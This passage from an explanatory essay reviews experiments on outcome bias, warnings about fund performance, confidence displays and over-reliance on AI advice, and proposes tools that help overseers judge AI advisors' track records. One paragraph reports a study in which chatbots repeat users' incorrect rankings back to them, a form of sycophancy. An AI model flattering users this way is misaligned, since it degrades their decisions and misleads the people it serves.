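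In a second experiment, with 120 people, Johnson and colleagues tried a blunter warning, which cited scientific research as showing that mutual funds "cannot perform any better than luck." It made people less willing to buy a fund with four good quarters. Moving the warning to the top of the advertisement had no clear effect. But the warning overstates the case, and a similar one about advisors in general would also discourage clients from using an advisor with a long and genuinely good record.

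A more accurate warning would state how much past performance matters. One proposed wording, based on Cornell's estimate of the noise in funds' results, is that less than a tenth of a fund's lead over its peers this year is likely to be repeated next year.

### Warnings that name a better clue

Newall and Parker tested whether a warning about fees would change which funds people chose. They asked 1,003 people to choose among four similar funds, in which higher past returns always came with higher fees. The best past performer had returned 8% a year and charged 2%, while the cheapest fund had returned 2% and charged 0.5%. With the standard warning, 12% of people chose the cheapest fund. With a warning that some people invest based on past performance but that "funds with low fees have the highest future results", 21% did.

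Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021), in *Persistence is futile*, tested the same warning over a longer period. They had 1,600 people choose between two simulated funds 60 times, with each choice standing for a month of investment. The funds were equally good before fees, and participants saw both funds' returns after every choice. Their pay depended on the returns of the funds they chose. This table shows how often they picked the cheaper one:

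| Participants and type of fund | No warning | Standard warning | Warning about fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had bought shares before, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Had bought shares before, active funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Had never bought shares, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The standard warning again did not help overall, and it led people with little financial knowledge to choose the expensive fund more often. The warning about fees helped most among people who had never bought shares.

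Participants learned little from the 60 rounds of results. Their choices of the cheaper fund rose by only about 5 to 10 percentage points, and they kept favouring whichever fund had just done better. The cheaper index fund had an expected advantage of 0.05 percentage points a month, while noise gave the monthly gap between the funds a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The cheaper fund would therefore win about 50.7% of months, and its average lead would take over 1,000 years to reach two standard errors, so people could never have learned the fact in the warning from experience.

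Clients choosing an advisor rarely have a clue as simple and reliable as a fund's fee. A warning only to be more careful may change their opinions but not their decisions. In an experiment described in the trade magazine CFO, nonprofessional investors read a company's press release with or without a disclaimer. Those who saw the disclaimer rated the information less reliable (4.86 out of 7, compared with 5.36), but both groups lowered their valuations of the company by about the same amount.

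Green reviewed 18 experiments relevant to mandatory disclaimers in advertising. The messages increased confusion in all 18, and were useless or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. Taha, who also worked on the 2010 experiment, argues that regulators should often ban sellers from highlighting a misleading feature rather than require a disclaimer. For fund advertisements, that could mean banning past returns. This would remove the temptation to rely on them, but also the little information they contain.

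### Explaining where a streak came from

In Powdthavee and Riyanto's coin-flip experiment, some students paid for predictions after a streak without knowing how the experimenters had produced them. *When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore and gave about half of them a full explanation. It included a diagram of how the experimenters would divide the predictions between heads and tails, so that some people would get a perfect record by luck.

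The experimenters also varied what happened to the 10-point price of a prediction. Some students paid it to the experimenters, as before, and others donated it to the charity CARE International. This table shows how many students bought the next prediction after a perfect record:

| Price and information | After three correct | After four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, no explanation | 27% | 36% |
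| Payment, explanation | 12% | 16% |
| Donation, no explanation | 68% | 90% |
| Donation, explanation | 32% | 45% |

Only 85 students saw three correct predictions in a row and 44 saw four, so each percentage in the last column is based on about 11 people. The regression for the fourth flip shows a similar pattern. Three correct predictions made students who got no explanation 18 percentage points more likely to pay for another. Powdthavee and colleagues report that this effect disappeared among students who got an explanation. Their listed coefficients add up to about 6 points, not the −0.3 they give, but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

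Among students who had the explanation but could donate, the corresponding effect was 23.5 points. About 5 of those points reflect a greater willingness to donate regardless of the record, which is reasonable because a donor may enjoy giving even if the prediction is useless. But that enjoyment doesn't explain why students donated more after a streak. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that some hoped a good deed would keep their luck going.

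The explanation was one of the more successful aids because it changed what people bought. It was also unusually complete, because the experimenters knew that the predictions were pure luck. Nobody can give a client a similar diagram for a real advisor whose results depend on both luck and skill.

Weiss-Cohen and colleagues note that fund companies start many new funds, promote those that happen to do well and discard the rest. Regulators could require advertisements to state how many funds the company had started, so that investors would know how many the advertised fund was picked from. This is another proposal, and it would work only if regulators could stop companies from leaving funds out of the count.

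### Advisors who explain bad luck

An advisor can also try to talk a client out of outcome bias. In *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?*, Bachmann (2018) had people make investment decisions with or without advice that removed any doubt about which choice was best by a standard that most theories of rational choice accept. Participants then received a gain, a loss or a neutral result at random.

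The advice could eliminate outcome bias in how people rated the decision, especially after bad results. But it didn't make losses easier to bear or make people more likely to stick with the decision. Among people who rated the decision equally well, those who had received advice reacted more strongly to a bad result and were less willing to make the same decision again.

Bachmann suggests that advisors should talk to clients about their feelings and expectations as well as the quality of the advice. Leaving this to the advisor is risky, because an advisor who has made a bad recommendation has just as much reason to blame a loss on bad luck as one who gave the best available advice, as in the experiment. A client who can't check the reasoning would do better to hear the explanation from someone who isn't defending their own advice.

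### Showing the spread of outcomes

Clients might judge a bad result more fairly if they had first seen how widely results can vary. Several experiments support showing people a range of outcomes instead of describing the odds. Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer reported in 2011 that people answered probability questions more accurately after watching simulated outcomes. In 2018 Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested displays of when a bus might arrive. People chose better times to leave for the stop when the display showed the possible arrival times as dots, each standing for an equally likely time.

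In 2013, Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley tried something similar with investments. Some participants used a tool that drew returns at random from a fund's possible results and built up a graph of them. They understood the fund's expected return and chance of loss better than people who saw only numbers, and they put more money into the fund. The improved understanding is stronger evidence for the tool than the extra investment, because taking more risk isn't necessarily a better decision.

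Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman found in 2020 that people overestimated a treatment's benefits when a display showed the uncertainty about its average effect instead of the much wider spread of individual results. A client could make the same mistake with an advisor. Someone who learns that a fund manager's average alpha is between 1% and 2% a year may be shocked when the fund trails the market by 8% in one year, although a manager with that average can easily have such a year.

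Another approach is to show results less often. In 1997 Richard Thaler and colleagues found that people who saw their investment results less often put more money into shares. The same year, Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters reported that people bet more when they learned the results of three rounds at a time. These experiments measured willingness to take risks, not ability to recognise skill, so showing an advisor's results in batches is still only a proposal for helping people judge advisors.

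Having overseers judge advisors on batches of results is worth testing. An advisor who is right 60% of the time gets 40% of single calls wrong, but has only about a 13% chance of getting more than half of a batch of 20 wrong. An overseer who waits for the whole batch is less likely to fire a good advisor in frustration. However, she will also take longer to notice that an AI system has broken down, so a separate alarm for obvious faults would be sensible. And if people underreact to strong evidence, as Augenblick and colleagues found, she may give the batch too little weight.

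### Showing an AI's accuracy and confidence

Developers can show an AI system's overall accuracy or its confidence in each answer. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's trust in a model was affected by both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they observed. It also cites a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability. That improvement wasn't enough to make people's final decisions more accurate.

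A confidence score can mislead if the system is overconfident, but people can sometimes learn to correct for this. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI system's answers to a visual task together with its stated confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The system was always right half the time, but its confidence meant different things to different groups. This table shows the share of correct judgments:

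| The AI's confidence | First 10 answers | Last 10 of 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe what people believed with the formula

log-odds of being right = b + w × log-odds of the stated confidence

where b is general trust in the system and w is sensitivity to its stated confidence. Their estimates for the start of the experiment were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so the typical participant thought that an answer given with 50% confidence had about a 65% chance of being right. People then adjusted both numbers after each answer. With reversed confidence, w had to become negative, and 44% of participants in that group hadn't learned to do well by the end.

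This experiment measured better judgments and not just trust, but its participants had an easy signal to learn from. Someone who understood the pattern perfectly could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. In a noisy field, an overseer may need to discover that events an AI system gives a 70% chance happen only 60% of the time. She would typically need about 130 such forecasts to get a record that is 20 times as likely under a 60% rate as under a 70% rate. If she never learns the outcomes, she may not correct her trust, just as participants without feedback did not correct theirs in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues.

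Adding information about each answer has produced disappointing results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 25% of a set of puzzles alone and between 54% and 61% with AI help. Almost all the gain came from seeing the AI's prediction. Adding probabilities, heatmaps or written explanations made no statistically detectable difference.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that appropriate reliance, meaning accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the AI's overall advice alone to 66.9% with explanations and a breakdown of the advice. But it rose because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling right advice from wrong. For example, if an AI system is right 70% of the time and its users follow 80% of its advice at random, they will rely on it appropriately in 62% of cases.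 If they follow 90% at random, this rises to 66%. If the system were wrong more than half the time, a display that persuaded people to follow it more often in this way would lower the score.

### Letting users adjust a forecast

People also follow an algorithm more readily when they can change its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports three experiments in which participants predicted high school students' rankings on a standardised maths test. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more money for more accurate predictions.

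In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. This rose to 76% if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% if they could overrule half of the forecasts. The second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed. In this experiment, 47% chose the model if they couldn't change its forecasts, and about 70% chose it if they could adjust them, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles.

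Unlike many displays, letting people adjust the model led to measurably better forecasts and higher pay. They did better because they used the model instead of their own, much worse, predictions, not because of their changes to it. In the third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again. Limiting the adjustments also led to better forecasts after people had received feedback.

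Letting people adjust an advisor's forecasts is a good way to get them to use an advisor that someone has already shown to be better, but it doesn't help them find out whether an advisor is better. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use the forecasts of an ordinary past participant if they could modify them. A company could therefore use a small adjustment control to get customers to accept a bad trading system.

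### Lessons and warnings about AI

Short lessons about AI have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 Estonian high school students either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then decided whether to accept ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, half of which were wrong:

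| Text | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 56% | 19% |
| Longer text | 49% | 37% |

The drop in the first column could easily be due to chance, but the rise in the second was statistically significant. If both kinds of mistake count equally, students were right about whether to accept ChatGPT's answer 62% of the time after the short introduction and 57% after the longer text, though with so few students that difference is also uncertain. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which a brief text did reduce reliance on incorrect AI advice, including one where the text warned people that a system performed worse on unfamiliar data.

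Telling people to distrust an AI system may not help them use its advice. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse during the experiment. According to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

Practice seems more promising than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French students aged about 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop where they practised predicting whether a prompt would get a useful answer, checking the answer and asking again if necessary. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot. When a vague prompt had produced a poor answer, 59% of them typically asked a follow-up question, compared with 28% of students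 who hadn't attended. The workshop students also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems.

The workshop seems to have improved decisions, but the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning students at random. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, which may have made the remaining group look better.

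Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that giving users an AI-literacy lesson made chatbots less likely to repeat the users' incorrect rankings back to them. However, the errors still affected the chatbots' advice and lowered the users' final performance.

Paying people to be accurate doesn't solve the problem either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI model that was usually wrong. Payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, well below the 27% that people achieved without AI. None of these lessons covered how to judge an advisor whose good advice can fail, which would require teaching people about luck as well as AI.

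### A proposed record card

A better summary of the advisor's record could also help an overseer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes simple summaries of AI systems' expected performance, because a benchmark score such as 85% means little to most users. The card proposed in this section applies that idea to a noisy track record, but it has not been tested.

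Suppose that an AI advisor has been right on 12 of 20 up-or-down calls, and that its latest call was wrong. The overseer believes that comparable advisors are right 50% of the time on average, and gives this belief as much weight as 100 calls. That weight is suitable if advisors' true hit rates have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The shrinkage formula then gives

(12 + 50) / (20 + 100) = 51.7%.

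Her card could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 12 right out of 20 |
| Average for comparable advisors | 50%, weighted as 100 calls |
| Estimated true hit rate | 51.7% |
| 95% range for the true hit rate | Roughly 43% to 61% |
| Chance that a guesser would do at least this well | 25% |
| Likely result of the next 20 calls | 6 to 15 right |
| Effect of the latest call | Estimate fell from 52.1% to 51.7% |

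A judge shown only "60%" would probably expect the advisor to get six of its next ten calls right, but on the card's assumptions there is only about a 3% chance that its true hit rate is that high. If each call is a bet that wins or loses $1, an advisor with a 60% hit rate earns an average of 20 cents per call, while one with a 51.7% hit rate earns about 3 cents, which trading costs could easily wipe out.

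Showing only "last call: wrong" would mislead in the other direction, because it might persuade the overseer to replace the system even though the miss lowered her estimate by less than half a percentage point. The entry for the next 20 calls should also prepare her for bad luck. If the system gets only seven right, she can see that this was quite possible from the start.

The estimate depends heavily on the weight given to comparable advisors. It would be 55% with a weight of 20 calls instead of 100, and 50.7% with the weight of 277 used in the earlier example. A company selling the system would prefer the smaller weight, so someone else should choose the weight, using the records of many advisors, including those that failed. The record on the card should also be restarted, or old calls at least given less weight, when the developer replaces the underlying model.

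A hit rate also leaves out how much each call gained or lost. For an AI trader, the card would have to show an estimate of alpha, shrunk in a similar way. For a forecaster who gives probabilities, it would have to show the difference between the forecaster's Brier score and that of a rival who answered the same questions.

Researchers could test the card by giving some overseers the full version and others only the hit rate, then simulating several years of results. The main measure would be how many skilled advisors each group kept and how many unskilled ones it dropped. If the full card only lowered reported trust without improving these choices, it would have failed in the same way as many warnings.

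### Judging the reasoning before the result

An overseer can prevent outcome bias by rating the advisor's reasoning before she knows the result. Brownback and Kuhn found that people who can look at results early usually do, so she has to write the rating down and leave it unchanged. Ratings of reasoning could also reveal skill faster than results do. Suppose she approves of 70% of a skilled advisor's arguments and 50% of an unskilled one's. If her ratings are independent, five approvals multiply the odds that an advisor is skilled by 5.4, while five correct calls in the earlier pool multiply them by only 2.5.

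Removing the result works only if the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones. If an unskilled advisor can win her approval just as often, her approval is no evidence of skill, however many arguments she reads. Without the result, fluent writing has more influence on her judgment, and modern AI systems can easily write fluently.

Experiments with AI explanations suggest this is a real danger. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when these came with explanations. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy didn't improve. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, when the AI was wrong, people who saw written explanations rejected its answer and found the right one 16% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw probabilities. The difference was not quite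 statistically significant.

Checking the facts in an argument is one possible remedy. Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources. According to research described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make it easier or more worthwhile to check the advice.

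An overseer could check a few specific claims, such as a company's debt or the date of a court ruling, before reading the advisor's conclusion. This would expose any claims that were invented, but it wouldn't show whether the conclusion follows from the facts. For example, an advisor may report a company's strong profits accurately, but they are no reason to buy its shares if the price already reflects them.

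The overseer could also form her own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this among the methods researchers have tried, along with delaying the recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that methods of this kind reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that people liked them less. These methods will help most if the overseer knows enough to form a useful view.

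A fixed rubric can limit the influence of style by making her answer the same questions about every piece of advice. For a market forecast, she might give up to two points for each of these:

- The advisor states a probability and a date by which the call can be judged.
- The factual claims are correct.
- The argument explains why the market price doesn't already reflect them.
- The advisor deals with the best reason to expect the opposite.

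The best evidence for rubrics comes from other fields. Clerc and colleagues used a rubric of zero to two points to grade students' science answers. Human graders agreed fairly well, at 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But those answers had known solutions, and raters can agree because the same irrelevant features impress them all. Research on hiring gives better evidence that fixed questions improve predictions. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that scores from structured job interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

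Rubric scores for advisors would need a similar check against results. If highly rated calls are right 55% of the time and poorly rated ones 50%, the overseer would need about 1,600 calls, split evenly between the two groups, for the gap to equal two standard errors. She could pool calls from many advisors instead of waiting for one to build a long record. Until she has done so, she won't know whether the standards in her rubric identify skilled advisors, only that highly rated advice meets them.
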